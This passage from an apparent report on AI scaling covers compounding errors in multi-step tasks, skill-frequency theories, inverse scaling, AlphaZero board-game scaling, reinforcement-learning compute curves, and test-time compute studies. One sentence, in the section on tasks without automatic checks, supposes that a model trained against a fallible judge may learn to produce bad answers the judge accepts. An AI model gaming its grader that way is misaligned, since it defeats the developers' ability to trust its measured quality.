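The scoring rule is a good explanation for abrupt improvement on tasks where long written answers must match exactly, but it does not explain the pattern on MMLU, where two groups using different models and measures both found a real turning point.

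### Fifty steps in a row

The exact-match formula applies to any job that fails as soon as one step fails. Suppose a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake. The whole job then succeeds with probability p^n. Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p), or about 0.69 / (1 − p) when p is close to 1.

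| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 61% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 95% | 693 steps |

The chance of completing all 50 steps jumps, as it did in the earlier twenty-step example, but the length of task that can be completed half the time grows steadily, becoming about ten times longer with each tenfold cut in errors. Raising accuracy per step from 99.0% to 99.5% doubles this length, though it barely changes the score on a test of single steps. If the error per step can't fall below some minimum, the length is limited too, to about 690 steps for a minimum of 0.1%.

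Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the idea on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, so a test of single steps would have shown little difference between them. Yet larger models went many more turns without a mistake.

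Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would have taken 69 turns to fall that far, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have dropped after the first turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When every earlier answer in the record was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, but larger models lost less, and models with over 200 billion parameters lost almost nothing. When the record contained wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and using a larger model did not prevent this. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were unaffected by earlier errors.

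A model that has made one mistake becomes more likely to make another. This effect begins only after the first mistake, so it does not shorten error-free runs, but it matters for tasks in which mistakes can be tolerated or repaired.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add within a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 added 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, that fivefold gap corresponds to success rates of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step, a difference that would be hard to detect with a short test.

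The formula can be wrong in either direction when its assumptions fail:

- **Errors cluster in certain jobs.** Suppose a model misunderstands one job in ten and then gets 90% of its steps right, but makes no mistakes on the other nine. Its average is still 99% per step, but it completes 90% of 50-step jobs, not 61%.
- **The model repairs mistakes.** If it catches and corrects nine errors in ten, 99% per step becomes 99.9%, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%.
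- **One step is much harder than the rest.** A step that fails half the time limits the whole job to 50%, however reliable the others become.

Sinha and colleagues add that better scores on their task are necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where a model has many possible actions and often several correct plans. They use the formula to argue that time horizons can grow exponentially even while the gains per step shrink.

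### How problem size grows with model size

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how large a problem models of different sizes can solve. They gave five reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, four kinds of problem with between 2 and 500 elements:

- **Addition:** sum a list of numbers.
- **Index:** give the number at a stated position in a list.
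- **Parity:** say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones.
- **Brackets:** say whether a string of brackets opens and closes correctly.

The success rate fell roughly exponentially as problems grew, as the multi-step formula predicts. Laber and colleagues calculated a characteristic size for each model. This is the increase in problem size that cuts the gap between the model's success rate and the level it finally settles at to 37% of its former value. They then fitted a power law relating characteristic size to the number of parameters. An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the parameters doubles the size of problem a model can handle.

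| Task | Characteristic size, 1.5 billion parameters | Characteristic size, 70 billion parameters | Exponent (95% interval) | Growth when parameters double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 26 | 363 | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.85) | 1.61 times |
| Index | 75 | 679 | 0.52 (0.19 to 0.86) | 1.43 times |
| Parity | 25 | 103 | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.57) | 1.19 times |
| Brackets | 27 | 34 | 0.07 (−0.17 to 0.30) | 1.05 times |

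For addition, the change corresponds to an increase in reliability from about 96% to 99.7% per number. The model with 47 times as many parameters makes about a fourteenth as many errors. Errors therefore fall less than proportionally, but each doubling of parameters still multiplies the solvable problem size by the same factor, so that size does not level off in the measured range.

The parity and bracket results are much weaker. The table uses whichever of two statistical models better predicted results left out of the fit, and for these two tasks the intervals include zero. The other statistical model gave an exponent of 0.69 for both, but it assumed that all five AI models settle at the same success rate on very large problems. That assumption did not hold on brackets, where the larger models settled near the 50% that guessing would give and the smaller ones settled near zero because they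 often failed to finish an answer.

Progress from one model to the next was also uneven. On the index task, the characteristic size was 615 for the model with 14 billion parameters but only 287 for the one with 32 billion. Size was not the only difference between the models. DeepSeek made all five by training existing models to imitate a larger one, and the largest of the five came from a different family from the rest. If the addition exponent held for models whose training text grew in step with their size, which these experiments do not test, ten times the training compute would allow about 3.2 times as many parameters and sums about 2.2 times as long.

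### Skills learned in order of frequency

Average loss falls smoothly even though some abilities appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory that accounts for both. In this theory, a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, called quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first.

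The derivation assumes that the kth most common skill in the training text has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and that each use of a skill the model lacks adds a fixed amount to its loss. Once the model has learned the n most common skills, its excess loss is proportional to the total frequency of the remaining skills, which is roughly proportional to n^(−a). If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N, so the excess loss follows N^(−a). Thousands of small jumps therefore add up to a smooth power law, but a benchmark that depends on a single rare skill shows only one jump.

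The amount of training text sets a similar limit. If a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn and appears once in every million tokens, the model needs a billion tokens to learn it. A skill ten times rarer needs ten billion. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this argument to developers who are short of text, and notes that repeating the same text adds no new rare skills.

The theory is less accurate on exact numbers. It implies that the exponent for data should be a/(1 + a), where a is the exponent for size. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, a is 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports the same kind of error, with the theory usually underestimating how fast loss falls with training time. The paper's rival "Domino" model predicts equal exponents for size and training time, which is closer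 to published results.

Evidence from real language models is also tentative. Michaud and colleagues sorted a model's predictions into skills using its gradients, the adjustments that training would make to its parameters, and found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed a power law. But *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that people often can't make sense of skills found this way. It also criticizes the theory for treating skills as independent when some build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later studies in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. It also cites findings that splitting the loss by type of example revealed sudden improvements that the average had hidden.

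The theory predicts that small models miss rare skills, but it doesn't explain why they don't eventually learn them with more training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. Each example of a rare task adjusts the model's parameters slightly towards solving it. In a small model, common tasks are still competing for the same parameters, and training on them undoes this change before the next rare example arrives. A large model has room to learn the common tasks well. Those tasks then cause only weak adjustments, so what the model learned from the rare example survives and can accumulate.

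Huang and colleagues first showed this in small artificial networks. They withheld a rare task for a set number of training steps and then presented the missed examples all at once, keeping the total number of examples the same. Narrow networks learned the task after each batch and forgot it before the next, while wide ones retained it.

They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two tasks that were unlikely to occur in it. One was to compare arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was a form of modular addition, in which totals wrap around as on a clock. When the tasks appeared rarely in training, only the larger models learned them. Those models also answered unseen examples correctly, so they had not just memorized the answers. The measured interference matched the explanation. In the 20-million-parameter model,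 adjustments from unrelated text often overlapped with the direction that would have improved the comparison task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.10 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was below 0.0001.

The Chinchilla formula also implies that extra text cannot fully make up for small size. By the new fit, a model with 7 billion parameters could not get its loss below 1.999 even with unlimited text, while Chinchilla, with 70 billion, has a loss of 1.974. But how often a task appears in the training text also matters, and Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples of a desired task might be cheaper than training a bigger model. They did not test very large models, and they present their mechanism as one of several reasons why size helps.

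### Scores that fall as models grow

Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern known as inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest to find such tasks, with a top prize of $100,000. Each entrant submitted a set of text-completion questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it.

One proposed cause is a distractor task, an easier problem inside the real one that models learn to solve first. Wu and Lo give the example of NeQA, which negates ordinary multiple-choice questions. A model that has learned none of the relevant facts scores at chance. A somewhat better model has learned the facts but ignores the "not", so it picks wrong answers and scores below chance. A still better model handles both. In an invented version with two options per question, a model that has learned no facts scores 50%. One that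 has learned 80% of the facts but always ignores the negation scores 10%, because it is right only on half of the questions it guesses. One that has learned 95% of the facts and handles 95% of the negations scores about 93%. Both skills improve with size throughout, but the score falls and then rises because models learn the facts before they learn to handle negation.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which finds tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, lists other causes suggested by the prize tasks: larger models can be better at imitating undesirable patterns in their training text, or can rely more on misleading signals in the question. The paper also mentions earlier findings that larger models gave more false answers on the TruthfulQA test. Its questions were chosen to defeat GPT-3, and no GPT-3 model beat chance. Wei and colleagues report that DeepMind's Gopher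 models also did no better than chance until the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 points above it.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested much larger models on eleven of the prize tasks, and on six of them the scores that had been falling likewise began to rise. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat on every task that had shown inverse scaling. When the prompt also included intermediate reasoning steps, many of the U-shaped trends rose throughout. However, someone has to write the examples for each task by hand, so they must already know which tasks the model gets wrong.

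## Reinforcement learning and board games

Board games are well suited to studying reinforcement learning because the rules decide who has won and a program can generate unlimited practice by playing itself. AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind, learns this way. A neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and training adjusts the network to match the improved moves and predict the results of the games.

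### Playing strength in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved copies of each model during training, had them play one another, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of games.

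The best rating for a given amount of training compute followed the same pattern on every board. It stayed flat at the level of very weak play, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and flattened again at perfect play. A player rated 500 points above its opponent wins about 95% of games. Jones notes that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time, as it would if it drew twice as many random numbers as its opponent and the highest number won.

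Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9×9 board took over 100,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. Even so, perfect play on 9×9 took less than three hours on one graphics card. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved as Jones included more board sizes.

Search during play could replace some of the training. With ten times the training compute, an agent could play at the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search, so one that had examined 64 positions per move would need only about four. Jones suggests that the two are nearly interchangeable because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

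### Why ratings and win rates have a ceiling

Jones used MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to set the rating of perfect play at zero. His agents played each opponent equally often from both sides, and the best of them won about half their games against MoHex. More compute could not have improved them further, though on a larger board the same compute would have left them room to improve.

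Draws can make ratings level off even earlier. In chess, a draw counts as half a win. Suppose an opponent draws 90% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. The perfect player scores 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 rating points. Against a slightly better opponent that draws 99% of the games, the lead shrinks to about 3 points. Near the top, large differences in compute can therefore produce very small differences in rating.

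In games with dice or cards, luck also limits the win rate, because the weaker player wins some games however well the stronger one plays. The table shows invented examples in which the best player wins every game decided by skill and half of those decided by luck.

| What limits the best player | Best possible score | Largest rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent draws 50% of games | 75% | 191 points |
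| Opponent draws 90% of games | 55% | 35 points |
| Luck decides 40% of games | 80% | 241 points |
| Luck decides 80% of games | 60% | 70 points |

Playing more games makes it easier to identify the better player but does not raise this ceiling. A player who wins 55% of single games has about an 84% chance of winning most games in a 101-game match and more than a 99.9% chance in a 1,001-game match, but the chance of winning each game is still 55%.

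### Larger agents that play worse

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero agents in four games. In Connect Four and Pentago, where players add pieces to form a line, ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of network size. In Checkers and Oware, where players remove pieces from the board, ratings rose with network size up to a point, then fell. Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings, so perfect play does not explain the decline in that game.

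Their explanation starts with how often positions occur. Every game begins from the same position, and the possibilities multiply with each move, so a few early positions are very common and most later ones are rare. The frequency of the kth most common position was roughly proportional to 1/k^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. Random play produced a similar pattern, which suggests the pattern comes mainly from the rules of the game.

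In Connect Four, agents evaluated common positions most accurately, although a conventional solver takes far longer to solve those than rare ones. This fits the theory from the previous section that models learn the most frequently used skills first. The fit is imperfect, because the error rose smoothly as positions became rarer, instead of jumping where an agent ran out of capacity.

Checkers and Oware differ from the other games because the number of possible positions shrinks again as pieces leave the board. Many games end in the same few positions, so some endgame positions are among the most common in training. In Oware, larger networks evaluated late positions better and early ones worse. The late gain matters less than the early loss, because search can easily find the right move near the end of a game but depends on accurate evaluations in the opening.

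Later in training, the largest Oware network got worse at evaluating positions from early in the game. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network loses some of what it learned about openings because their correct evaluation changes as the agents improve, but keeps what it learned about endgames because the result of a nearly finished game is already settled. This remains a hypothesis. Removing all late positions from training did not solve the problem, and the pattern was less clear in Checkers.

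### An S-shaped curve for language models

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a similarly predictable curve in the training of language models. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. They measured its pass rate, the average share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, and fitted the formula

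R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes 16 times the compute when B = 1 and four times when B = 2.

Some design choices raised the ceiling, A. In an early version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Before this change, the programs that generated attempts and the programs that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities, which distorted the training. A different loss function, the formula that turns marks into adjustments of the model, also raised A substantially. Other choices mainly affected efficiency, such as how to average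 the loss over attempts and whether to keep processors busy by generating attempts and training on them at the same time.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a method they call ScaleRL. The table shows the fitted values for ScaleRL and three larger versions.

| Version | Ceiling A | Steepness B | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
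| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Longer answers, about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

A developer who compared the first two versions after a short run would wrongly choose the standard one. By the formula, the standard version has made 97% of its total gain after 16,000 GPU-hours, while the large-batch version has made only 66% but ends up higher.

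The effect of a design choice also depends on the rest of the method, so a developer can't add up the gains from separate experiments. When Khatri and colleagues undid the choices in ScaleRL one at a time, including the more precise arithmetic, the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model stayed within their margin of error of 0.02, and most of the differences were in efficiency.

The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-shaped formula fitted to the first 50,000 hours predicted an accuracy ceiling of 0.645, and the curve did level off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or perfect accuracy. The S-shaped formula succeeded, but the test was less demanding than the doubling of compute suggests. By the fitted values, the model had already made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 hours and would have made 98% at 100,000. Forecasting the ceiling from the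 first 5,000 hours, when the model had made about a fifth of its gain, would have been much harder.

### Are the gains worth the compute?

When OpenAI (2025) announced its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it reported that reinforcement learning showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. The company had used ten times more compute both for training and for reasoning before an answer, and still saw clear gains. It did not report how much each increase had contributed.

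In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord accepted that performance was rising but argued that further gains would soon become too expensive. Using the o1 charts described earlier, Ord estimated that reinforcement-learning compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to raise AIME scores as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute did. A later OpenAI chart was roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. One likely reason reinforcement learning needs so much compute is that it may give the model only a single score after thousands of tokens, while pretraining gives it feedback on every token.

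Ord attributes the rapid early progress to reinforcement learning starting from a tiny share of the training budget. Increasing its compute tenfold added little to the total at first, but adds far more once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. Ord read an xAI chart as suggesting that the company's Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025.

| Reinforcement-learning compute, relative to pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Growth in total training compute |
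|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |

Ord estimates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement-learning compute. He assumes that such a gain takes 100 times the pretraining compute or 1,000 times the inference compute, and squares the inference figure to get the one for reinforcement learning. He cites Jones and Epoch AI for the 1,000. But Jones found that 15 times the search compute matches ten times the training compute, so 100 times the training would match 225 times the search, and the final estimate would be about 50,000 instead of a million. Jones's rate comes from small networks playing Hex, so neither estimate is a reliable guide to language models.

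In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for problems a model can already solve. It also agreed that reinforcement learning makes harder tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs, but it disagreed that the resulting costs would last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took around 43 million output tokens with a model from April 2025 and 5 million with one from December. The cost fell by about two thirds. Epoch AI also expected the returns to training to have improved since o3. As evidence, it cited the steeper slope mentioned earlier for ScaleRL, which Khatri and colleagues had trained with far less compute than OpenAI used.

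### Measurements from 2026

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports a more controlled test using chess. The researchers pretrained small language models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. The models' success rate on a single attempt rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

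That amount depended on pretraining. Models pretrained on more games improved faster, and models with a lower pretraining loss reached a higher success rate after the same reinforcement learning. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern when it was trained on mathematics. The amount of reinforcement learning that can replace a given amount of pretraining therefore varies, and two models with equal loss can gain different amounts from the same reinforcement learning.

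For the chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. This result can be reconciled with Ord's argument. Suppose that performance rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in either kind of training, and that the gain from reinforcement learning is a third as large, as Ord's million-fold estimate implies. The best split is then 25% for reinforcement learning and 75% for pretraining. Increasing reinforcement learning alone therefore stops being worthwhile well before it dominates the budget, but increasing it alongside pretraining remains worthwhile. Ord thought that pretraining had stalled, which would rule out increasing both, but the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss from February 2026 suggests otherwise.

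It is harder to determine whether reinforcement learning eventually reaches a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model. One was the S-shaped formula. The other had no ceiling and was a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two were often almost indistinguishable. When the researchers continued to step 350, using nearly twice the compute, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning.

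*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate all change predictably with training compute. A developer who adds compute but keeps these settings fixed may therefore see less improvement than one who adjusts them.

### Tasks with and without an automatic check

All these training experiments used tasks whose results a program could check. The rules of Hex determine who wins, and a chess puzzle has a known solution. Khatri and colleagues used software to compare final answers in mathematics and ran tests on the code their models wrote. Such checks need little enough computing power to be repeated millions of times, and they do not become less accurate as the model gets stronger.

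Checking a model's answers helps train it only if the model sometimes succeeds. Khatri and colleagues' method compares 16 attempts at the same problem and learns from the differences in their scores. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of problems produce a mix of successes and failures. At 1% the figure is 15%, and at 10% it is 81%. This helps explain why progress on a hard task can be slow and then speed up. Better pretraining can help by producing the first few successes.

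When no program can mark the result, as with an essay or a business plan, developers need people or another model to judge it. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), checking only the final result takes little compute but gives a weak signal, while a trained judge can assess intermediate steps but uses extra compute. A judge can also be wrong, and its errors matter most on difficult tasks. If a judge accepts every good answer and 5% of bad ones, about 5% of the accepted answers are bad when half of the attempts are good, but 71% are bad when only 2% of the attempts are good. In the second case, training mostly reinforces mistakes. As the model improves, it may also learn to produce the kind of bad answer that the judge accepts.

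Training on tasks with checkable answers might improve performance on other tasks too, but the evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained one Qwen model and one Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tasks in other fields one improved while the other got worse. A developer therefore cannot assume that more training in mathematics will produce better essays or business plans. The curves measured so far suggest that more reinforcement-learning compute will keep improving results where answers can be checked easily and accurately and the model already succeeds occasionally. Where only a fallible judge can grade the work, more compute could help much less, and accurate judging may help more than additional attempts.

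## Experiments with more computation per answer

A trained model can give better results when it uses more compute on each answer. The simplest way is to let it write a longer chain of reasoning before answering. It can also make many separate attempts at the same problem, which researchers call repeated sampling, or submit an answer and then revise it. In a search, a second model scores partial solutions and the first continues only the promising ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls all these methods test-time scaling. The model's parameters stay the same, so these experiments can isolate the effect of the extra compute fairly cleanly.

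### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, coverage is 1% after one attempt, 63% after 100 and more than 99.9% after 1,000. The table shows the coverage for four invented problems and the average of the four, which is the coverage on a test with equal numbers of each.

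| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | >99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

Coverage of a single problem, meaning the chance that at least one attempt solves it, rises from about 10% to nearly 100% within a hundredfold increase in attempts. Average coverage across problems rises much more steadily, by 16 to 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase, because different problems reach high coverage at different numbers of attempts.

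Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found similar gains with real models. They drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics and programming, and the share of problems solved at least once often rose almost in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. But extra attempts can't help if the chance of success on each one is effectively zero. The Pythia models, which were probably trained on less code, solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

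Generating thousands of answers is useful only if there is a way to recognise a correct one. Software tests did this for the programming tasks, but MATH, a set of competition problems, has no such check. On a sample of MATH problems, the model Llama-3-8B's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

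Voting fails when a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer turns up in 5% of attempts and one wrong answer in 30%, the right one may occasionally win a vote among ten attempts, but it has almost no chance among 10,000. A better way of judging the attempts might pick the right answer much more often. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that had reached the right answer on school-level problems, and over 90% of them contained sound reasoning, which a judge could in principle detect. Software tests can also be unreliable. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same code could pass the tests on one run and fail on another, and on 35 of 122 contest problems, solutions known to be correct failed the tests.

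### Search and revision on easy and hard questions

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for the best way to use a fixed amount of computation per answer. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 MATH questions, which they sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model got each one right in 2,048 attempts. They also trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate after each step of a solution how likely it was to reach the correct answer. In their main search method, beam search, the model writes several possible first steps, then several continuations of the few that the verifier rates highest.

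On the third and fourth of five difficulty levels, beam search beat choosing the best of many complete answers. On the two easiest levels, more search lowered accuracy. The search seems to have found solutions that the verifier wrongly rated highly, including some that ended in repetitive steps and some that were only one or two steps long. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions.

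Snell and colleagues also trained the model to revise its own answers. Accuracy rose gradually with each revision, but the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the system still had to choose among all the versions. Picking the best method for each level of difficulty roughly matched the accuracy of the best-of-many approach with as little as a quarter of the compute. This comparison excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question.

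With extra inference compute, the model could also outperform one 14 times larger, but mainly on questions it already solved some of the time. On the hardest questions, using the compute for more pretraining worked better. The coverage formula may explain why, since a hundredfold increase in attempts greatly raises the chance of at least one correct answer when p, the chance of success per attempt, is 1%, but barely raises it when p is one in a million.

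### The UK AI Security Institute study

Both of those studies used models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder tasks with far larger computing budgets. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models.

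They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench: jobs to carry out on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro: changes to real software projects
- FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems
- HealthBench: medical conversations, which a judge model marks against doctors' criteria
- Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions from many fields

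They added earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. One of the hacking benchmarks has 71 challenges, and the other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

Each model attempted every task five times under each condition, with a limit of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. When the text of a run grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right or, for HealthBench, how many points it earned. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the system had saved its answer. The hacking runs all included feedback.

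On most of the benchmarks, a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model could not tell which. The scores are therefore closer to coverage than to final-answer accuracy, and they cannot fall as the budget grows. When McFadyen and colleagues marked only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. They dropped most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

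The table compares scores at each benchmark's usual token budget with scores at the study's limit. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Study's limit, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
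| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points because evaluators already use a budget close to the study's limit. That gain came from 37% more tokens, which would be about 9 points per tenfold increase if the rate held. HealthBench gained almost nothing from over 600 times as many tokens. The conversion is rough, partly because the usual limits for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam count only the text a model writes, while the study's limits also count the text it reads.

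The two largest gains are the least certain, with margins of error almost as wide as the gains. Only 12 problems came from FrontierMath, all from a public set that may have been in newer models' training data.

### What counts as a plateau

McFadyen and colleagues said a curve had reached a plateau if the score was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. They calculated this rate by dividing the points gained over the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, so a gain of less than about 0.3 points from that doubling counted as a plateau.

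By this definition, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, and all ten were still improving at 50 million on the 71 hacking challenges. On HealthBench, the scores of all six models had flattened within the usual budget. On The Last Ones, scores had flattened for two of the five models. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, probably flattened because it was already completing a large share of the steps. Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro gave mixed results.

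FrontierMath was the only benchmark on which newer models clearly plateaued later. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, plateaued first there, though the pattern was weaker without feedback. The plateau test is also very sensitive with so few problems. Each model made 60 runs per condition, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, enough to put the model well above the threshold.

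Many runs also ended long before the limit, because the system stopped a run if the model submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended between 92% and 100% of runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench. A flat curve on those benchmarks may mean that the models had run out of new answers, and a method that pushed them towards different ones might improve the results. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple set-up for all models and regard their results as a lower bound on what inference compute can achieve.

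### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, a threshold meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within the model's reach. Efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes to solve those tasks. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty.

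| Benchmark | Reach, points | Reliability, points | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Hacking challenges | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

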